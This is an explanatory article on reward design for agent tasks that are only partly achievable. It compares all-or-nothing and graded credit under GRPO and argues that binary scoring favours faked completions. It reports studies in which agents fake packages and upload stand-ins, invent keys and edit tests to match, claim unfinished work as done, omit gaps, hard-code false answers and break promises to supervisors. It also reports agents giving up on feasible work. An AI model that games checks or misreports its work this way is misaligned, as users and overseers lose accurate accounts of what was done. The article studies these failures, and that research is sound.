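# Partial Credit and Honest Reporting in Rewards for Partly Achievable Agent Tasks

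## How agents are trained and graded, and what makes a task only partly achievable

In machine learning, reward design is the practice of scoring an AI system's behaviour so that training on the scores produces the behaviour its developers want. The scores rarely match what developers want exactly, and the system learns whatever raises them. Tasks that an AI agent can only partly finish show this problem clearly. If someone asks for five things and only four are possible, the most useful response is to do the four and explain what stopped the fifth. Whether training encourages that response depends on how unfinished work is scored and whether the explanation gets any credit.

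### Agents, rollouts and graders

An agent is a large language model that works in a loop with tools. The model reads an instruction, proposes an action (a shell command, a web search, a file edit), gets back the result and proposes the next action, until it stops and writes a final message to the user. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, runs the commands and ends the run. The agent's behavior depends on both the model and the harness. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses and found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's.

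A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final message. Because the model samples its text at random, the same agent produces different rollouts on the same task, some better than others. Each rollout has a transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and ran, and an outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

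A grader is the code, model or person that turns a rollout into a score. Unit tests and programs that inspect the end state are fast and reproducible, but they can reject valid answers in a form their writers did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on one benchmark, partly because a grader that expected 96.124991 marked 96.12 as wrong. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and loosened the harness, the score rose to 95%. A judge model can assess free text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to check them against human ones. People give the best judgments but are slow and expensive. The choice of grader matters a good deal for unfinished work, because unit tests don't check the agent's final message. Unless the agent has to fill in a fixed form, it describes what it left undone in prose, which only a judge model or a person can score.

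### How a score changes the agent

In training, the grader's output becomes a reward, a number attached to the rollout. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines two common rewards for programming problems. Let $r$ be the share of a problem's unit tests that a program passes. The binary reward, also called all-or-nothing scoring, is 1 if $r = 1$ and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate reward is $r$. So a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets a binary reward of 0 and a pass-rate reward of 0.9. Pass-rate reward is a form of graded credit, or partial credit, in which the reward rises with the share of the requirements met.

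Reinforcement learning uses these numbers to adjust the model's weights so that high-reward rollouts become more probable. The usual methods for language models are policy-gradient methods, where "policy" means the model viewed as a set of probabilities over what to write next. Each update slightly raises the probability of the text in rollouts that did well and lowers it for rollouts that did badly. To judge how well a rollout did, an earlier algorithm, PPO, uses a separate model that predicts how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the separate model and compares rollouts with one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training".

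GRPO works as follows. The trainer samples $N$ rollouts of the same task from the current model (Li and colleagues used 16), and the grader scores each one. Every rollout then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight rollouts succeed under a binary reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update reinforces the two successes and discourages the six failures, and a clipping rule limits how far any one update can move the model. The advantage applies to the rollout as a whole, so the update also reinforces any foolish detour in a successful rollout.

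A rollout's reward matters only relative to the rest of its group, so a rollout that scores 0.8 is reinforced if the group averages 0.5 and discouraged if it averages 0.9. When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes the typical case, a hard question on which all eight rollouts fail and score zero. An update also cannot reinforce behaviour that no rollout in the group displayed. If none of sixteen attempts ends with a frank account of what is missing, a generous reward for frank accounts has no effect on that update.

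### Requirements an agent can and cannot meet

A coding agent might be asked to build an export tool for a company. The task has five requirements, meaning separately checkable things that it asks for: read the data, convert it, write tests, document the tool, and upload the result to a partner's server. Each requirement carries 0.2 of the total weight. The server requires credentials, but nobody has supplied any.

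A subgoal is a requirement, or a group of requirements, that a grader can score even if the rest of the task is incomplete. Reading and converting the data could form one subgoal, since a single check on the converted file covers both. Requirements can also depend on one another. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, records which checks are prerequisites for others, and if a prerequisite fails, every check that depends on it also counts as failed. In the export task, the upload to the partner comes last and no other requirement depends on it, so a failed upload doesn't affect the scores for the other four.

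The export task is therefore partly achievable, meaning that with its tools, inputs and budget, the agent can meet at least one requirement and cannot meet at least one other. This definition draws on *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes feasibility, determined by the task and its environment, from success, which also depends on the agent. An agent can fail a feasible task through its own mistakes. The paper treats feasibility as a yes-or-no property of a whole task, so it would class the export task as infeasible. That is correct, but it leaves out the four fifths of the work that the agent can do. Here it makes more sense to assess the feasibility of each requirement separately.

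Requirements go unmet for different reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training on tasks that were "partly or entirely infeasible". The obstacles included missing network access, disabled tools, the size of the task, and questions about an image that wasn't attached.

The upload is impossible as it stands because the agent has no legitimate way to get the credentials. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built four small software repositories that each need a package the agent cannot get. The package is on a private server that requires credentials, on a corporate server visible only from inside the company network, in a vendor's kit that users must obtain through the vendor's own channel, or on a server whose security certificate the agent's machine does not trust. Other requirements are impossible because what the user wants does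 not exist. In one example from Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, the user wants eleven records recovered, but only five ever existed.

Suppose instead that the credentials worked, but the export had so many files that the agent would reach its limit on time or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) before uploading the last one. The requirement would then be too large for the budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an internal budget, mostly the tokens an agent spends on its own reasoning and actions, from an external one, such as the money, weeks or warehouse space its actions use up. A run that exceeds its cap stops there and counts as a failure. Whether such a requirement is achievable depends on both the work and the budget, and a large enough budget would make it achievable.

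If the instruction said "the partner" and the company had two partners, the upload would be underspecified. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes underspecified tasks from infeasible ones with a shopping example. A user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week" and get a larger size, and the agent finds several recent shirts. The agent can resolve this by asking which shirt the user means. But if the larger size is out of stock, clarification won't help, and the user has to change the request.

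Huang and colleagues also removed or blurred the context (which source, which account) and the constraints (what the agent may touch) in the task instructions. Unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points compared with fully specified versions of the same tasks. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended rules fell by 73.0 points, as agents broke rules that the instructions had left vague or unstated.

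Finally, the upload might be hard but possible. The agent has the credentials and an ample budget, but the server uses an outdated protocol that the agent gets wrong nine times out of ten. The agent should keep trying, and a report that the upload is impossible would be false.

People who build such tasks also have trouble telling impossible tasks from hard ones. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) generated impossible tasks automatically by running several agents on solvable tasks, then removing the tools that every successful run had used. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. The rest could still be done with other tools, so they had only become harder. Anthropic warns of the opposite mistake. When a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, a broken task is a likelier explanation than an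 incapable agent.

### Why an agent often confuses them

In the middle of a run, these cases can look the same. A refused connection could result from a missing password, a mistyped address, a server that is down for a minute, or the wrong choice between two partners. The decisive evidence may also come late, as in the "trap" tasks that Chen, Hayashi and colleagues include, where the input looks usable and the blocker appears only once work has begun. Persistence sometimes helps. *LHAW* (2026), a study of underspecified long tasks, points out that an agent can recover some missing information by exploring, for instance by listing a folder's contents.

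Agents tend to err towards attempting tasks they can't complete. Cheng and colleagues had nine models judge, before starting, whether a task was feasible with the tools at hand. On the impossible tasks, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrongly went ahead 23.5% of the time, and the worst, the small Qwen3.5-9B, 73.9%. Larger models were not reliably better. The largest Qwen3.5 model did better than the smallest, but the largest Llama 3.1 model did worse than one about a sixth its size. Having one model plan and another carry out the plan helped much more. Alone, Qwen3.5-122B wrongly went ahead on 57.8% of the impossible tasks and GPT-OSS-120B on 24.3%, but with Qwen as planner and GPT-OSS carrying out the plan, the rate was 2.6%. This is plausibly because a planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before any work starts, which reveals the missing one early.

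Models also overestimate their chances of finishing within a budget. Lin and colleagues replayed recorded runs and, at every turn, had the model either estimate how much more budget the work needed or declare it impossible. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time when 60% of the budget was gone, and their warnings came only in the last fifth. Stopping runs when the model declared the work impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points, presumably because some of the stopped runs were hard but achievable.

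More general tests of self-assessment have found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that all the models tested were overconfident about their chances of success, and that several frontier models became more overconfident as a multi-step task went on. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model's estimates of its chance of success, made after the work was over, averaged 77%, while its actual success rate was 22%.

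Even a correct diagnosis may not change what the agent does. In a baseline test by Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, the agent identified the blocker in 54 of 64 blocked terminal tasks, but it also abandoned the task formally, for the right reason and without a fabricated result, in only 26 of those. Abandoning is the correct answer in that benchmark, but it would be a poor answer to the export task, where most of the work is still worth doing. In one of Matter's logs, the agent quotes its rule against writing substitutes for missing packages, concludes that it should report failure, and then redescribes the substitute as "providing the missing dependency", all in a single reply.

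### Four ways the export task can end

With no credentials for the partner's server, a rollout of the export task can end in any of these ways:

| Ending | First four requirements | Upload | Final message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest partial delivery | Done | Not done | Names the upload as not done and gives the missing credentials as the reason |
| Faked upload | Done | A stand-in that looks real | Presents all five requirements as complete |
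| Silent partial delivery | Done | Not done | Describes the four finished parts and leaves out the upload |
| Giving up at once | Not attempted | Not attempted | Declares the task impossible |

An agent might fake an upload with a script that copies the file to a local folder and prints a success message. Matter's agents similarly faked packages. When a package failed to install, they wrote a stub with the same name but without the real functionality, and the tests ran against that. In one repository, a test checked a signature against a secret key that the agent did not have. The agent invented a key, wrote a replacement package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

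Silent partial delivery requires some finished work for the agent to report, so it does not appear in Matter's experiments, where the whole task is to get the tests working and a run ends in a fake, a reported failure or an exhausted limit. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) records a similar case. An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the main repository, so the changes never reached the requested pull request, which tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The word "Done" makes this an overclaim, a statement that work was done when the agent's own record shows it was not. If the message had listed only the merge and the tests, it would have been an omission, which leaves a gap unmentioned without claiming that everything is complete. Both behaviours were already known, as *MIRAGE-Bench*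 (2025) lists skipped steps, premature reports of success and fabrication among the things agents do when a goal is unachievable.

An agent that gives up at once can be completely truthful. If it finds no credentials and stops, it may report the obstacle as accurately as an agent that honestly delivers part of the work. But the company gets no converted data, tests or documentation, even though none of these needed the partner's server.

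## Why all-or-nothing scoring favours hiding a gap

Under a binary reward, honest partial delivery of the export task scores 0 because the upload fails its check. The four finished requirements and the accurate explanation add nothing to the score. Silent partial delivery and giving up at once also score 0. Only the faked upload can score 1, if the grader accepts the stand-in as real. A rejected fake scores 0, the same as honest partial delivery, so faking the upload can't lower the agent's score.

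### The payoff argument

The undetected-fake rate $q$ is the probability that the grader accepts a faked completion as real. Suppose $q = 0.3$ for the export task, perhaps because the grader usually looks for the file on the partner's server but sometimes accepts a success message in the log instead. The faked upload then scores $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$ on average, and the honest delivery scores 0. The difference is $q$, so faking scores higher on average unless the grader catches every fake.

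Suppose a GRPO group of eight rollouts contains one faked upload that passes and seven honest partial deliveries. The mean reward is $1/8 = 0.125$, so the fake's advantage is $+0.875$ and each honest rollout's is $-0.125$. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes these about +2.65 and −0.38 but doesn't change their signs.) The update makes faking more probable and honest delivery less probable. A rollout that gave up at once would also get −0.125, so the update doesn't favour doing the four feasible parts over giving up.

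The grader catches a fake seven times out of ten. If the caught fake was the only one in its group, all eight rollouts score 0 and the model learns nothing. The update discourages a caught fake only when another fake in the same group gets through, and then it discourages the honest rollouts just as much. Successful fakes therefore move the model towards faking, with no group moving it towards honesty.

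How quickly this happens depends on how common fakes already are. If 5% of rollouts fake the upload, about 11% of groups contain a fake that passes. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the average push that one group gives when its rollouts choose between two kinds of answer. Applied to the export task, with $f$ for the share of rollouts that fake and $n$ for the group size, it is

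$$(n-1)\, f\,(1-f)\, q$$

With eight rollouts and $q = 0.3$, the push is about 0.10 when the policy fakes in 5% of rollouts and about 0.53 when it fakes in half. The drift therefore starts slowly and speeds up. A better grader lowers $q$, which slows the drift but can't reverse it.

### The same argument about answering questions

A similar argument applies to plain questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) defines a binary grader as one that gives every answer either 0 or 1 and always gives 0 to an abstention such as "I don't know". The paper proves that, whatever the model believes about the right answer, abstaining is never its best response. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 on average and abstaining scores 0. The paper also reviews popular evaluations and finds that the vast majority use binary grading.

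A developer can weaken the incentive to fake a result by checking more carefully, because a better check could catch the fake. No amount of checking removes the incentive to guess, because a lucky guess really is correct. To remove that incentive, the developer has to change the scoring rule.

### Do fakes pass, and do agents try them?

The payoff argument assumes that $q$ is above zero, which seems safe with judge models. *OPD Before RL* (2026) followed a model trained on scores from a judge that checked each response against a rubric. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for, and the judge could still give these responses high scores. The researchers then had a judge regrade the suspicious responses, with instructions to ignore bare claims and quote supporting text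 for each criterion it marked as met. The rubric scored criteria separately, so this is evidence that judges are fallible, but it doesn't show that the all-or-nothing rule was at fault.

The argument also requires that the model fake at least occasionally, and current agents easily do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models long but feasible file-review jobs, asked them to report how they had scoped the review, and compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent had not looked at every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs it claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so it admitted the gap in only about one in five. The models tested are finished commercial products, so the rates are weak evidence of how often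 a model fakes before any reinforcement learning. But a developer who continues training a model like these will find many false reports in the rollouts.

### A training test of the payoff comparison

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether this kind of reward comparison predicts what a model learns. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" always earns $b$, because the reward has no check for it. The answer "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the function fails. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff, while "buggy" is an honest attempt that earns $r$ with probability $p$. By this simple comparison, the model should keep answering honestly when $pr > b$ and learn to bluff when $pr < b$.

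The experiments trained small models in seven conditions, four with logic puzzles, two with code and one with school mathematics. In all of them, "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward. The honest answer was still present at the end of every run with $pr/b$ above 1. In six of the seven conditions, it had disappeared by the end of runs with $pr/b$ far enough below 1.

Slightly below 1, some runs recovered because training improved the model's honest attempts enough to bring more reward than bluffing before the honest attempts disappeared. To test this explanation, the researchers ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's starting success rate, so that improving brought no extra reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all the control runs collapsed into bluffing, while five of the runs with a real checker stayed honest and two were undecided.

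The export task has no such way out. Under a binary reward, an honest report that the upload is missing earns 0 however well the agent writes it, so the ratio of the reward for honesty to the reward for faking is zero, and practice can't raise it.

Their experiments also show that the simple comparison leaves out the effect of training on correct functions. "Correct" is the right answer for those functions, but the updates that reinforce it also make the model more likely to call buggy functions correct. When they trained a code model at a ratio of 1.25, where the comparison favours honesty, it called only 26% of buggy functions buggy after ten steps. When they left the correct functions out of training, the figure was 92%, although that model soon called every correct function buggy as well. Something similar could easily happen with agents, because "everything is done" is the right final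 message on fully achievable tasks, and reinforcing it there may make it more likely on the export task too.

Another result suggests that the models were bluffing rather than confused. Before training on the logic puzzles, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish the puzzles by their answers. After a model had collapsed into bluffing, the same probe still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the model had kept the information but stopped reporting it. These were small models that gave short answers, and agents that work for hours may behave differently.

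### Does the model track what graders reward?

The payoff argument doesn't require the model to know anything about graders, so even a model with no concept of a reward would drift towards faking uploads. A model that does form beliefs about its grader could also hide gaps in tasks quite unlike its training tasks whenever it expects the grader to count completions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence that reinforcement learning produces such models. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. This training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task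 at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. In many of the documents, a constraint blocked an agent's task.

They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can finish the work only by using it. With a checkpoint from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty broke it 9% of the time. With an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

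The growing sensitivity was specific to graders. On harmless matters of coding style, the late checkpoints also shifted further towards what they believed the grader preferred, while the relative influence of users, company leadership and the law changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. On one style choice, one of these models shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 for its original version. The other shifted 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

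I put a fair amount of weight on the o3 result, because the two copies differ only in what they believe about the grader and the leadership. But it comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in unintended ways. The 9% figure is encouraging because it suggests that such a model becomes much more honest once it expects honesty to be rewarded, but it also suggests that the model may stay honest only while it expects this.

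### OpenAI's explanation of o3, and a rival one

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that o3 would sometimes claim actions it had not taken or tasks it had not completed. OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning can teach a model to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. Its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), similarly warns that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task. In OpenAI's tests on blocked coding tasks, GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3 (17% against 47%), after training that rewarded it for admitting failure. OpenAI's explanation concerns the chance that a false claim passes the grader. Scoring honest partial work at zero is a separate factor, and OpenAI doesn't say how much it contributed.

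In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports that on large tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped the trickier parts and listed everything else it had done without mentioning the gap. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded skipping the parts where failure would be obvious and not mentioning them. In the export task, a judge that read only the final message might well pass a rollout that never mentions the upload, so omitting it can have its own chance of success. However, Greenblatt doubts that perfect incentives would remove the whole problem.

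The rival explanation doesn't require any fake to pass. On a fully achievable task, a rollout that scores 1 completes all the work and ends by reporting that the work is done. If training contains only such tasks, every rollout that scores 1 includes both the work and the report, and the updates reinforce both. The model may learn to end with a report of success, and then write one for the export task too. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known example from a video game, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* offers a variant, in which training environments don't consistently teach models when to give up, so they persist by default.

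If the rival explanation is right, false reports should not depend much on whether anyone would catch them. *Why do models task game*, a study of agents that only appear to finish their work, has evidence on both sides. In one environment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and mark its work ready only if it succeeded. The automatic test that would have caught a failure was switched off. In one rollout the model noticed this and submitted a version that broke the display. The researchers reran that rollout many times from just before the decision. When they inserted a notice that the test was back on, the false submissions disappeared, while a notice that it was still off had at most a small effect.

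In another rollout the timings were noisy, and the model had convinced itself that the true time was under the limit. The same notice did not help there. The model marked its work as ready in 73 of 96 reruns without the notice and in 55 of 57 with it. Many models in the study also wrote misleading final reports without any sign in their reasoning that they planned to deceive. Their reasoning often contained little more than a remark that it was time to summarise the work. That looks like a habit, though rewards could have created it.

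Both mechanisms probably operate, and they need different fixes. A stricter grader lowers $q$, which weakens the incentive to fake, but it does not address a habit of claiming success that formed on tasks where every such claim was true. To break that habit, training has to include tasks with unachievable parts and score honest reports about those parts higher than false ones.

### Telling a model how its work will be graded

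A small experiment from 2026 tested whether a model behaves differently when the prompt describes a different grading rule. It used a task from *Why do models task game*, in which the agent is told to add a marker file to a small Python package, write a hook that runs the type checker mypy on every source file and blocks the commit if it finds errors, fix any type errors that come up, and commit its changes. The package already contains errors, so a hook that works as instructed blocks the commit until the agent has fixed them all. The agent can fix them, force the commit through (by skipping the hook, deleting it or silencing mypy), or stop without committing.

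The experimenters used Qwen-3-Coder-30B, an open model that doesn't reason before it answers, and first varied the number of errors, with 100 runs each at 10, 51 and 258. Workaround commits showed no clear trend, at 25, 33 and 22, but effort fell as errors increased. The number of runs that quit rose from 58 to 64 to 76, and the number that quit without editing any code from 1 to 50 to 71.

They then kept the 258 errors and added a paragraph about grading to the prompt. In one version, only a commit that passed the hook cleanly would earn credit. In the other, the score would be the share of type errors fixed, even if no commit landed. Each version again had 100 runs of at most 100 steps, which is too few steps to fix 258 errors but enough for a good deal of honest partial work.

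| Out of 100 runs | No mention of grading | All-or-nothing | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began a repair that mypy confirmed | 2 | 1 | 41 |
| Committed through a workaround | 22 | 12 | 12 |

Under proportional grading, none of the runs finished the repair, but far more of them started it. Announcing all-or-nothing grading barely changed effort compared with the prompt that didn't mention grading, so the increase came from the promise of partial credit. The model rarely mentioned grading in its output, and did so more often in the all-or-nothing runs (19) than in the proportional ones (7).

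This supports only half of the payoff argument. As the argument predicts, the model did hardly any honest partial work when that work earned nothing. But the argument also predicts more cheating under all-or-nothing grading, and in this setup the grading rule had no detectable effect on cheating. With 100 runs per version, the experiment could have missed a difference in the cheating rate of up to about nine percentage points in either direction.

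The experiment also counted workarounds by inspecting the files, and it did not score the final messages. In one all-or-nothing run, the agent repaired nothing and then said the task was complete because the existing errors were not part of the requirements, although the instruction had told it to fix them. A run like this counts as quitting even though the message hides a gap, so the table can't show whether the grading rule affected honest reporting.

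The experiment also tested only one non-reasoning model and gave it no reward. The prompt only described a grading rule, so the experiment measured how an already trained model responds to a description. In the payoff argument, faking spreads because many training updates reinforce fakes that pass, and a single prompt cannot reproduce that.

In another environment from *Why do models task game*, the reasoning model DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed the task more than ten times as often under a binary reward as under partial credit. The model had to write a function that tests whether a number is prime, and it could read the script that computed its reward. One of the six tests wrongly required the function to report that 7 is not prime, so the model could pass all six only by hard-coding a false answer. An honest solution earned 0 under the binary reward and 5/6 when the reward was the share of tests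 passed. Making the partial credit smaller did not make the model cheat more, so it seems to have mattered whether honest work earned anything at all, rather than how much.

The prime-number task leaves the model very few options, and the researchers call it highly contrived. An agent that can tell someone about the broken test has much less reason to cheat. When the researchers gave the model a tool for asking the user a question, hard-coding fell from 12.2% to 0.4%.

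People also overstate their work when a threshold decides whether they have succeeded. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had 154 students make words from seven letters in one-minute rounds and then check their own work. One group was told only to do its best, a second had a goal of nine words per round, and a third had the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. The students believed that nobody could compare their claims with their workbooks. In the three groups, 10.5%, 22.7% and 30.2% claimed at least once to have made nine words when they had not, though the effect of the money was not statistically significant. False claims were most common after near misses. In rounds with exactly eight valid words, students in the three groups overstated 15%, 34% and 48% of the time. An agent that has finished four of five requirements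 is in much the same position. Most students never overstated. No group earned money per word, so the experiment doesn't show what partial credit would have done. In *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019) later found that harder outcome goals made the ethical effects worse, while learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance.

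## Dividing a task into subgoals and scoring each one

Under graded credit, an agent that finishes four of the export task's five requirements scores more than an agent that finishes none. Suppose a task has $n$ requirements. The grader checks each one and records $c_i = 1$ if requirement $i$ passes and $c_i = 0$ if it fails. Requirement $i$ also has a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. Graded credit is the weighted sum of the checks:

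$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, c_i$$

A binary reward is the product of the same results, so a single 0 makes the reward 0. The pass-rate reward for code is the weighted sum with every weight equal to $1/n$.

In the export task, honest partial delivery now scores 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and giving up at once scores 0. If seven rollouts in a GRPO group deliver the four feasible parts and the eighth gives up, the mean is 0.7, so the update reinforces the seven and discourages the eighth. A binary reward would give all eight the same score.

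### Who writes the checks

The checks often already exist. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents work across simulated apps and unit tests determine whether they succeeded. It defines an agent's progress as the share of these tests that pass. Only tests that fail before the agent acts are counted, so an idle agent has a progress of zero.

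That precaution matters because some checks verify that nothing bad happened, and an agent that does nothing passes them. Rupawalla (2026) calculated what an agent could score by taking no action in *Bank-World*, a benchmark of 50 tasks in two simulated banks. It would score zero on 45 tasks because it would fail a mandatory requirement. On the other five, its maximum score would range from 0.67 to 0.90 if the judge model passed everything that the code didn't check.

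A program can also generate the checks. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products. For each task, a worker looked at one target product and wrote a shopping request that it would satisfy. When the agent buys something, a program compares the purchase with the requested attributes, options and price. This makes new tasks easier to add, since nobody has to write a test for each one.

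In Strands Agents' *Partial Completion Evaluator*, a scoring tool for testing agents, a judge model divides the task into sub-steps itself when it grades the run. In the documentation's example, a user asks an agent to find a flight, book it and email a confirmation. The run scores 0.4 if the booking fails and 0.8 if only the email fails. Equal weights would give 0.33 and 0.67, so the judge is applying unequal weights that nobody specified. In the second run the agent also tells the user that the email failed, but the scoring scale only covers how many sub-steps the agent completed.

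A judge that invents the sub-steps can grade tasks that nobody has written checks for. But it may divide the same task differently from one run to the next, and the tool's documentation lists wrong division as a common problem. In training, if the judge found three sub-steps in one rollout of a task and five in another, part of the difference in reward would come from the judge. A fixed list of checks avoids this problem.

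### How much each requirement counts

Ma and colleagues weight all checks equally, so the designer doesn't have to judge how important each one is. But a requirement with more checks then counts for more of the score. If the export task had six tests for the data conversion and one for each of the other four requirements, the conversion would account for 60% of the score, even if the company cared most about the upload.

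WebShop also counts every requested feature equally, then multiplies the result by a factor for the type of product:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The last term in the numerator is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. One request in the benchmark is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. This request has two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. If the agent buys waterproof black-and-blue sneakers for 80 dollars with hard soles, it scores 3/4.

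The reward includes a type factor because different products can share features. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, may both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and available in packs of two. According to *ExpeL* (2023), the factor is 0 if the product's text doesn't match the target's at all, 0.1 for a very weak match, 0.5 for a weak match when the search query and category also differ, and 1 otherwise. A purchase with every requested feature therefore scores only 0.1 if the text match is very weak.

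The average WebShop score can be far above the rate of full success. The best agent that Yao and colleagues trained averaged 62.4 out of 100 but fully satisfied the request only 28.7% of the time. Human experts averaged 82.1 and fully succeeded 59.6% of the time. Researchers can also report a graded score without training on it. In *VH-GPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the WebShop score but train their agents on a binary reward, given only for a perfect purchase.

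Rupawalla sets unequal weights by hand. In one task, the agent has to divide a partnership's assets among three partners. The correct main answer counts for 0.40 of the score, the required actions for 0.18, the method of valuation for 0.16 and the treatment of an unpaid debt for 0.12. A workpaper, proper conduct and an accurate status share the remaining 0.14. In tasks where the agent also talks to a simulated colleague, equally weighted executable checks make up half the score, and weighted criteria for the judge make up the other half.

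Some requirements in these tasks apply only if the colleague raises them. If the colleague never asks a question, Bank-World leaves the requirement to answer it out of both the numerator and the denominator, so the agent isn't penalized. A designer could treat impossible requirements the same way. The export task would then have four requirements, and honest partial delivery would score 1. But the grader would need to know in advance that the upload was impossible, and for many real tasks nobody knows which requirements are impossible.

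### Dependencies and mandatory requirements

A plain weighted sum treats requirements as independent. WebArena-Pro fails every check whose prerequisite has failed, so an agent cannot earn credit for steps that rest on a mistake. WebShop's type factor does this less strictly, giving little credit for matching features on the wrong kind of product.

Bank-World uses a stricter rule. Some requirements are mandatory, and failing any one of them sets the whole score to zero:

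$$R = G \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, c_i$$

Here the gate $G$ is 1 if every mandatory requirement passes and 0 otherwise. The main answer and the required actions are both mandatory in all 25 single-turn tasks, where the agent gets one instruction and no further user messages. Across the benchmark, all 41 attempts that moved money or waived fees without matching approval scored zero, regardless of the rest of their work.

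The gates leave little room for partial credit. Rupawalla ran each model eight times on each task, which gives 200 single-turn attempts per model:

| Model | Mean reward | Scored 0 | Partial credit | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 71 | 19 | 110 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 95 | 28 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 112 | 4 | 84 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 121 | 11 | 68 |

Including the multi-turn tasks, only 130 of 1,600 attempts (about 8%) earned partial credit, so the score is close to binary even though its formula is graded. This small amount of partial credit can still change a ranking. Gemini has a higher mean reward than Opus but fewer full marks, though with only 25 tasks the difference could easily be chance. On one equipment-financing task, Gemini's mean reward was 0.939, but it earned full marks in only one of eight attempts. In the other seven, it overwrote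 a note without preserving a fact about an earlier review, which lowered its reward by 0.07 each time.

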